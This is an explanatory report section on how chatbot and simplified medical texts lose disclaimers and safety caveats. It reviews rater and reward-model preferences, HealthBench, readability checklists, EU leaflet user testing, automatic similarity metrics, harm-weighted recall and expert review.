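Chatbots have largely stopped telling users that they are not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to each model three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. The only 2022 model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the drop could reflect differences between companies.

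Sharma and colleagues found a similar decline in disclaimers when they asked models to interpret medical images, from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and the average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. Models that interpreted images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers.

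Losing a disclaimer differs from losing a caveat, because a disclaimer does not depend on the content it accompanies. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise. They excluded suggestions to consult a doctor, and a warning about a particular drug would not have counted either. Even in 2022, only 0.3% of answers about medication safety had a disclaimer, but the study does not show how many of those answers warned about interactions.

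One answer in Denecke and Gabarron's survey included advice to ignore heartburn because it "is never dangerous", followed by a disclaimer that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion. It lacked the caveat that chest discomfort can come from the heart. Across the survey, disclaimers had no consistent relationship with whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The decline in disclaimers is therefore a change in how companies' models present themselves, and only weak evidence that their advice has fewer caveats.

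### Preferences for detail and explained caveats

Raters and reward models have often favoured longer answers, which leave more room for caveats. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research suggesting that this preference partly reflects better content and that extra detail can make an answer more helpful. It also notes that models may write longer answers when uncertain because they hedge more. A preference for longer answers can therefore offset a dislike of hedges.

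But a preference for length also rewards padding, so developers have tried to train it away. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalize long answers. They compared concise correct answers to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, with wordier correct versions averaging 477. An older reward model scored the wordy versions higher, but several newer ones were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was wordy. If the same happened with medical text, a complete leaflet could score lower than a shorter one containing a mistake.

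All the participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) considered it important to know how certain a chatbot is, particularly on high-stakes topics such as health. Many felt that a signal of low confidence would prepare them for mistakes, and one participant would want the confidence to be 100% for their own health. People can sincerely want to be told about uncertainty and still give a higher rating to an answer that expresses none.

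A specific caveat can make correct advice more popular. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) asked 100 adults in Bangalore to choose between chatbots that recommended either the correct treatment or a common but inappropriate one, such as antibiotics for a cold. A majority preferred the inappropriate advice. In a second group of 100, who saw the correct advice with a short note, a larger share preferred the correct advice.

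One note concerned an 18-month-old with diarrhoea. It explained that antidiarrhoeal medicine works quickly but is not recommended for children under two. Unlike a hedge such as "I'm not sure", this contraindication made the advice easier to accept, because the note acknowledged the treatment people expected and gave a reason against it.

### Excessive hedging

Raters are sometimes right to mark down a hedge. In an example from Shekar and colleagues, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor answered no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". The hedge made the answer look careful but left open an option that the doctor had ruled out.

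Hedging correct answers also has a drawback. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people answered 50 questions with a model's help and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. The model hedged five correct answers among the first 20 for one group and expressed certainty about five wrong ones for another.

| Model's early mistakes | Good decisions in the early rounds | Good decisions in the later rounds |
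|---|---|---|
| Hedging correct answers | 66% | 98% |
| Certainty about wrong answers | 76% | 86% |

Unnecessary hedging did more harm than overconfidence at first, but people recovered from it once the model's wording matched its accuracy. Those who had seen overconfident answers still made more mistakes later. Patients who read a leaflet once do not get this kind of feedback, so they may never learn which hedges to take seriously.

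*Why Bother Me Again?* also describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which players of a word game were more satisfied with plain advice from GPT than with advice that contained hedges or expressions of certainty. A hedge is useful only if it appears more often when there is real doubt. In this experiment, the hedges and expressions of certainty did not depend on whether the advice was correct, so it was reasonable for players to ignore or dislike them.

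### HealthBench

Some developers now evaluate models with criteria that reward appropriate hedging. OpenAI's HealthBench tests how models respond in realistic health conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for it, with a separate set for each conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following. One of the benchmark's seven themes is responding under uncertainty, which includes hedging appropriately when information is incomplete or medical knowledge is uncertain.

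*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion adds or subtracts points. A language model can apply the criteria, but it has to check whether an answer meets a particular requirement instead of picking the answer that gives the better impression. A general bias against hedges is therefore less likely to affect the score. If a physician has written a criterion about telling the patient to call an ambulance, an answer that omits this advice loses points however professional it sounds.

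Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model for free users, performed comparably to the company's frontier models on OpenAI's own health evaluations. This suggests that good performance on these evaluations is no longer limited to paying users. However, an overall score combines many criteria, so it does not show how often either kind of model omits a warning. An answer graded out of 40 points that loses five for a missing warning can still earn 35.

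### When the pressure favours caveats

The evidence that hedging lowers an answer's rating is strongest for hedges that express the writer's own doubt, when a rater or reward model compares whole answers and the instructions don't mention uncertainty. The penalty in human ratings is small, but training can amplify it because a model learns from many thousands of comparisons. Penalizing length as well further encourages the model to drop hedges, since a shorter answer has less room for them.

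A preference for confident writing is less likely to remove contraindications and signs that call for urgent care. "Do not take this with warfarin" is already assertive, so raters who like confidence have no reason to mark it down, though they may not notice if it is missing. Rewarding a professional tone is therefore more likely to remove statements about weak evidence or an unresolved diagnosis, while a low grade target is more likely to affect warnings that contain long names.

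Grading favors keeping caveats instead of dropping them when graders know which ones to look for and lose nothing by rewarding them. Physicians' criteria identify these caveats directly, and the Bangalore experiment suggests that patients can also reward a caveat when it explains why the advice differs from what they expected. Asking raters only whether a text is clear, trustworthy and professional does not have this effect, as the approval of the simplified brain scan report shows.

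## Measures that detect missing caveats

A rater or a program can detect a missing warning only by comparing the text with something outside it, such as the source, a list of facts that patients need, or the decision a particular patient faces. Many common measures of patient texts involve no such comparison, and some give a better score when a warning is deleted.

### Checklists for human raters

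*The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) and User's Guide* (Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach, 2013) presents a checklist that many health researchers now use alongside readability formulas. The version for printed materials has 17 items on how easy the material is to understand and seven on whether readers can tell what to do. Raters agree or disagree with each item, and the score is the percentage of applicable items they agree with. None of the items covers risks, warnings or uncertainty, and Shoemaker and colleagues state that PEMAT does not assess accuracy or comprehensiveness.

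Two of the items can reward deletion. One gives credit for including only essential information. The other requires writers to define medical terms, which include drug classes according to the guide. The warfarin leaflet uses the word "anticoagulant" without defining it. Only ten of the understandability items apply to such a short text without pictures or tables, so deleting the warning that contains the word could raise the score by ten percentage points, but defining the word could raise it by the same amount and keep the warning.

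PEMAT raters also have to ignore what they already know about the subject. This helps them read as a patient would, but it leaves a pharmacist who notices the missing warfarin warning with nowhere to record it. In the study by Zaretsky and colleagues, GPT-4's discharge summaries scored much higher on PEMAT than the originals, even though doctors often found omissions in them.

The Clear Communication Index, from the US public health agency CDC, focuses more on risk. One of its 20 questions asks whether a material explains what experts know and don't know about the topic. Three more ask whether it explains the nature of a risk, covers both the risks and the benefits of what it recommends, and puts numerical probabilities into words or pictures. But raters skip these three if the material doesn't mention risk.

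Suppose a leaflet earns 13 of the 14 points for its core content and recommendations and contains no numbers. It names a risk without explaining it and omits the benefits, so it earns neither of the two risk points that apply and scores 13 out of 16, or 81%. If the writer deletes the risk, the score becomes 13 out of 14, or 93%, which is above the CDC's target of 90. Explaining the risk and adding the benefits would give 94%, but would take more work than deleting the risk.

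The University of Oxford's *The DISCERN Questionnaire* is for publications about treatment choices. Raters answer 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5 and then give an overall rating. They consider whether the publication describes the risks and benefits of each treatment, what would happen without treatment, and any gaps in knowledge or disagreements among experts. The instructions tell them to be wary of any suggestion that a treatment affects everyone in the same way.

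| Checklist | Risks | Uncertainty | How deletion could raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMAT | No item | No item | The text loses undefined medical terms or details that seem inessential. |
| Clear Communication Index | Three questions, if the text mentions a risk | One question | Removing all mention of risk removes the three questions. |
| DISCERN | One question on the risks of each treatment | One question | No question directly rewards it. |

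DISCERN is the best of the three measures at detecting the loss of a whole category of caveats. A leaflet that lists no side effects should score 1 out of 5 for risks. But if a leaflet lists 12 risks and a rewrite drops the warfarin interaction, a rater who sees only the rewrite could still reasonably give it a 5.

### User testing of medicine leaflets in the European Union

EU law requires a medicine's package leaflet to reflect consultations with the patients it is for, and to enable them to "act appropriately". These rules cover all medicines authorized since 30 October 2005. Companies can choose how to consult patients, and user testing is one accepted method, according to a 2009 European Commission guideline republished by Kosovo's medicines agency (AKPPM, 2025). Croatia's regulator still relies on this guideline in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package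 leaflet* (HALMED, 2026).

*User test*, a presentation by Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines regulator, describes the usual procedure for testing a leaflet. After a pilot with two or three people, the company runs at least two rounds with ten people each. An interviewer asks each participant about 15 questions, and the participant looks for the answers in a realistic copy of the leaflet. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency notes that testers often count information as not found if the search takes more than two minutes. Participants then answer in their own words, so they cannot succeed just by pointing to the right paragraph.

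When a leaflet is tested, at least 90% of participants should find the information, and 90% of those should understand it, for an overall pass mark of 81%. In a test with 20 people, at least 17 would have to succeed. Twenty people is a small sample for testing a warning about a dangerous interaction. If only 70% of all patients could find and understand the warning, about 11% of such tests would still reach the mark by chance. Even a leaflet that truly meets the mark may leave almost a fifth of its readers unable to find or understand a particular warning.

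Whether the test reveals a missing warning depends on how the company writes the questions. Sherwood tells assessors to check that the questions cover the key messages. If the company bases those messages on what is known about the drug, it can ask what a patient taking warfarin should do, and nobody will find the answer in a leaflet that omits the warning. A company that works from the finished leaflet will not ask about the missing warning. Also, 15 questions, some of them about layout, cannot cover every caveat in a long leaflet.

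Sherwood also advises against yes-or-no questions and questions whose answer is "talk to your doctor", which participants can answer without understanding the danger. Asking for the reason as well is a better test. *User/readability testing*, from Hungary's regulator, OGYÉI, similarly recommends testing whether patients correctly understand the risk information in the extra safety materials that accompany some drugs.

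Sherwood argues that leaflets need testing, although companies sometimes say they don't because the doctor explains everything. Patients forget, side effects can appear later and a patient may become pregnant during treatment, Sherwood notes. With drugs sold without a prescription, an adult may give a supposedly safe medicine to a child or take it for too long before seeing a doctor. Each of these situations could become a test question about a caveat that an average reader seems not to need.

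User testing can show whether a patient would act on a warning, which makes it a better measure than any checklist. But it requires interviews with at least 20 people. A company can afford that for a leaflet that goes into every box of a drug, but not for each of the thousands of rewrites a chatbot might produce in a day.

### Overlap and similarity scores

Developers therefore rely on automatic measures. *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (Chang, Huang and Chen, 2026) used most of the common ones. BLEU and ROUGE both measure overlap with a version written by a person. BLEU mainly measures how much of the model's text appears in the human version, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the human version appears in the model's text. If the human version leaves out a warning, a model that keeps it gets no credit and may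 lose points.

BERTScore compares meaning instead of exact words. A language model represents each word in context as a list of numbers, and the program matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. "Blood thinner" can therefore be scored as similar to "anticoagulant", but the final score averages over all the words. Suppose a 400-word leaflet loses the 16-word warfarin warning and is otherwise unchanged. If the best matches for those 16 words fall from 1.0 to 0.8, the BERTScore drops by only about 0.004. Lee and colleagues' similarity score had the opposite weakness of penalizing harmless rewording.

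Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) compared 21 measures in *Making Knowledge Accessible*. They had two models, Mistral-Small 3 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, simplify biomedical abstracts that human experts had also simplified.

| Measure | Human experts | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 12.70 | 11.82 | 11.49 |
| Dale–Chall grade | 9.40 | 12.31 | 12.41 |
| BERTScore | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
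| Length relative to the original | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Mistral matched the experts on BERTScore, and Githinji and colleagues conclude that it preserved the content about as well as the experts did. On average, however, the experts lengthened the abstracts by 9%, while Mistral shortened them by 17%. The prompt also told the models to remove confidence intervals and p-values, which can be the only signs in an abstract that a result is uncertain. An equal BERTScore therefore doesn't show that both versions kept the same caveats.

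Using all 21 measures helps less than it might, because several of them give similar results. Five of the six readability scores correlated at 0.7 or above with one another, and BERTScore correlated at 0.9 or above with the measures of word overlap. None of the 21 checks whether a particular fact is present. The only safety measure is a program that detects toxic language, and it found virtually none in any of the texts. Githinji and colleagues acknowledge that the program may miss oversimplification or misplaced emphasis.

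Factual-consistency scores such as AlignScore and SummaC test whether the source supports the rewritten text. They can detect invented doses and reversed instructions, but not omissions. The consistency measure that Ribeiro and colleagues added to their reward has the same limitation.

Figures from Chang and colleagues illustrate this weakness. The table compares two older models on a scale from 0 to 100:

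| Measure | T0PP | Bart-base |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.90 | 24.37 |
| ROUGE, single words | 24.07 | 59.39 |
| BERTScore | 85.55 | 89.21 |
| AlignScore | 68.86 | 61.53 |

T0PP's texts overlapped little with the human versions but scored higher for factual consistency. Different wording could explain some of the low overlap, but BLEU also penalizes short texts, and T0PP's BLEU score of below 1 suggests that it left out a great deal. The two models had nearly the same BERTScore.

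### Measures that look for what is absent

One way for a program to detect omissions is to turn the source into questions and try to answer them from the rewritten text alone. The warfarin leaflet would yield the question "Who should not take these tablets?", which could not be answered from the version without the warning. For the liver report in Lee and colleagues' study, asking what the lesion might be would have shown that the rewrite left out the possibility of cancer.

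Trienes, Joseph and colleagues developed this idea for medical texts in *InfoLossQA* (2024). They collected about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs describing what language models had deleted or made vague when simplifying 104 abstracts of medical studies. This list is more useful to an editor than a similarity score because it shows what to restore. Language models were unreliable at finding the losses themselves and did not apply the same standards as people. The RepQA accuracy test also uses questions, but only one per answer, so it can easily miss a caveat.

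Claim-by-claim recall splits the source into separate statements and calculates the share that the rewrite keeps. It covers the whole source, so it doesn't depend on someone thinking of the right question. But the claims have to include their hedges and conditions. If the program turns "the drug may reduce falls" into "the drug reduces falls", a rewrite that drops "may" will appear complete.

A language model judge can also rate completeness directly. Chang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate texts for simplicity, accuracy, completeness and brevity. This treats completeness as a separate goal, but a single completeness rating does not show which statement is missing, and a developer who averages the four ratings gives the model being rated credit for brevity when it cuts a warning.

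### Weighting claims by harm

Plain recall counts every claim equally. Suppose a leaflet contains ten claims: the warfarin warning, an instruction to get help for trouble breathing, and eight ordinary facts, such as how to store the tablets. A clinician gives the warfarin warning a weight of 10, the breathing instruction 5 and each ordinary fact 1, for a total of 23. Harm-weighted recall is the combined weight of the claims that remain, divided by this total.

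| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin warning (10) | Missing | Kept |
| Breathing instruction (5) | Kept | Kept |
| Ordinary facts (1 each) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Plain recall | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Harm-weighted recall | 13 of 23 (57%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |

Summary A scores higher than Summary B on plain recall, but much lower when facts are weighted by potential harm. B leads on the weighted score whenever the warfarin warning counts for more than three ordinary facts, so clinicians who disagree on whether to weight it at 5 or 20 would still choose B.

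In other cases the result would depend on the weights, and clinicians may disagree about how severe a harm is or how many readers face it. Someone also has to assign the weights for each kind of document, but HealthBench's points for individual criteria show that this can be done on a large scale.

### Combining readability with completeness

#### A weighted sum

A developer who measures both readability and completeness needs a rule for choosing between texts. The simplest is to average the two scores. Suppose Summary A scores 95 out of 100 for readability and Summary B scores 60. If readability and harm-weighted recall count equally, A averages 75.8 and B averages 73.5. Summary A ranks higher even though it omits the warfarin warning, because its higher readability offsets its lower recall.

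Giving recall more weight would fix this example. But recall would need about 77% of the total weight to guarantee that no difference in readability could outweigh the 30-point gap in recall. At that weight, keeping one ordinary fact about storing tablets would offset a loss of almost 15 points of readability, so the change that protects the warning would also encourage the model to keep everything else.

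The same kind of trade occurs in practice, as in Evgin and colleagues' ranking of systems for simplifying radiology reports. Checklists also allow it. If all 20 questions of the Clear Communication Index apply to a material, it can miss the points for uncertainty and for risks and benefits and still reach the target score of 90.

İlgen and Hattab (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation*, propose a broader composite score for clarity, trustworthiness, tone, cultural relevance and actionability, which combines automatic measures with people's ratings. Their criticism of existing measures is sound, but their score leaves out completeness, and they have yet to test it against users' judgments. Summing more qualities also creates more ways for high scores elsewhere to offset a missing warning.

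#### A floor on completeness

If required caveats are treated as a floor, the developer rejects any text that lacks one, then compares the rest for readability. Summary A lacks a required caveat, so it fails however easy it is to read. The writer can still simplify Summary B, for instance by explaining "anticoagulant", and has no reason to keep every ordinary fact.

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) lists information that must appear on a medicine's packaging, and the guideline that AKPPM republished identifies the name, strength and route of administration as critical for safe use. Leaflets also have mandatory content, and regulators supply templates for it. Companies that use the template must still consult patients, so a leaflet has to be both complete and usable.

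A high floor can produce a leaflet that patients give up on, even though there may be a good reason for each required statement. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, the European Commission found that the language of package leaflets is often too complex and the layout not always user-friendly. Older people and those with low literacy are at a particular disadvantage. A floor therefore works best when it contains only caveats that pass the removal test for the leaflet's readers.

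A system that automatically rejects any text missing a required caveat needs a reliable checker. If a program judges each of ten required caveats correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will wrongly reject about 40% of complete texts. Having a person review the rejected texts would reduce the number discarded by mistake. A checker that is too lenient is worse, because it accepts vague phrases such as "bad kidneys" as adequate caveats.

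#### Layered text

Writers can avoid some of these choices by putting a plain summary beside the full version. The European Patients' Forum (2025) proposes adding a key information section to medicine leaflets, written in lay language and formatted to stand out. The section would include information for groups such as pregnant women and children, and an instruction to read the full leaflet as well. The CDC's website similarly recommends including only the most important information and telling readers where to find more.

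The evidence for layering is limited. RAPS reports that the Commission did not find enough evidence that adding such a section would be useful, and planned to look at a similar idea that the European Medicines Agency was testing in its public assessment reports. The European Patients' Forum cites a 2018 randomized survey by Mühlbauer and colleagues, in which alternative leaflets improved people's understanding of side effects. This supports presenting risks differently, but does not show that readers of a short summary will read the full text when they need it.

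Readers may miss a warning that appears only in the full version. In its guidance, Cochrane expects some people to read only the key messages. Under PEMAT, a definition behind a hyperlink is not enough on its own to explain a term, because readers may be confused by links or unable to follow them.

Layering protects patients better when the summary has a required minimum of content. The warfarin warning and the breathing instruction belong in the plain text at the top, while the storage advice and trial details can go underneath. This makes the summary longer, and someone has to update both versions whenever the advice changes. But the writer doesn't have to fit every true statement into a sixth-grade text.

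### Expert review

Many studies of simplified texts recommend that an expert check the result. A clinician who knows the subject can notice a warning that is missing from both the rewrite and the source, which measures of recall cannot detect. But reviewers often disagree and can miss changes, as the radiologists who approved the simplified brain scan report did.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability of German Online Medical Texts* (Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on 60 German web articles about health. Three reviewers with a background in medical informatics judged the rewrites for accuracy, clarity and plausibility. They agreed 54.6% of the time, and their Fleiss kappa was 0.264, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

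The researchers prompted the chatbots to use simple language "without reducing the content", but ChatGPT-3.5's versions averaged 278 words, compared with 1,409 for the original articles. A word count would have flagged these texts for closer inspection, though it would not have shown what was missing. Microsoft Copilot's versions were the longest, averaging 1,040 words, and also the most readable. Because of Copilot's input limit, the researchers had to submit the articles in parts, which may have helped it keep more of the content. Submitting discharge summaries by section had that effect in the study by Rust and colleagues.

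The reviewers found some clear errors. For example, Copilot's version of an article on endometrial cancer called it the most common cancer among women in Germany, but breast cancer is more common. Other changes are harder to judge. A cardiologist quoted in one article said that in women, any new complaint between the nose and the navel is "usually heart related". ChatGPT-3.5 dropped the cardiologist's name and wrote that many symptoms in women can indicate heart disease, which is more cautious and probably more accurate. A reviewer checking fidelity to the article could mark this change down, while one checking medical accuracy could approve it.

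Miftaroski and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of judging medical content without specialist knowledge, and to doubts about whether the original websites were correct. In *Who Reviews the Rewrite?*, a reply published in August 2026, Dave objects that the agreement figure cannot separate unclear texts from differences between the reviewers. The study did not report a scoring guide, reviewer training or a procedure for settling disagreements. It is also unclear whether the reviewers rated accuracy, clarity and plausibility separately or made a single judgment.

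Reviewers may agree more often when they have something definite to look for. The doctors who reviewed GPT-4's discharge summaries agreed far more often on completeness, for which they had a list of required elements, than on accuracy. Charnock, Shepperd and colleagues (1999), in *DISCERN*, found that raters agreed more closely if they had used their questionnaire before or knew the field professionally. AHRQ, in *What Is the PEMAT?*, recommends that raters score the same two materials independently, discuss their differences and repeat the process until they agree on most items. A hospital could train its reviewers in the same way with a list of the caveats each leaflet must contain.

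Dave's main objection is that expert review fits only one of the two ways people use these models. A hospital that rewrites a leaflet can have a specialist check it before publication, but a patient who pastes the same leaflet into a chatbot at home wants an explanation immediately, and nobody reviews the answer. Miftaroski and colleagues designed their study to imitate the patient's situation, with free chatbots and a simple prompt, but recommended expert review, which is available only when a hospital does the rewriting.

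For hospitals, Dave wants researchers to test whether specialists reliably find clinically meaningful omissions, and whether a model plus a reviewer does better than a human writer. Miftaroski and colleagues assume that checking a model's text takes less time than rewriting the original by hand, but they did not test this. Checking could save little time if the reviewer has to compare every statement with the source, which is the surest way to find an omission.

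For patients at home, Dave recommends measuring whether readers with different levels of health literacy understand the rewrite, notice its errors, trust it to the right degree and intend to do the right thing. Developers need to check the model before patients use it, for example by testing it on leaflets with known warnings and counting how often it omits each one. They could also have the chatbot compare its answer with the leaflet and restore any missing warnings before it replies, although the unreliable results from *InfoLossQA* suggest that they would need to test this step too.
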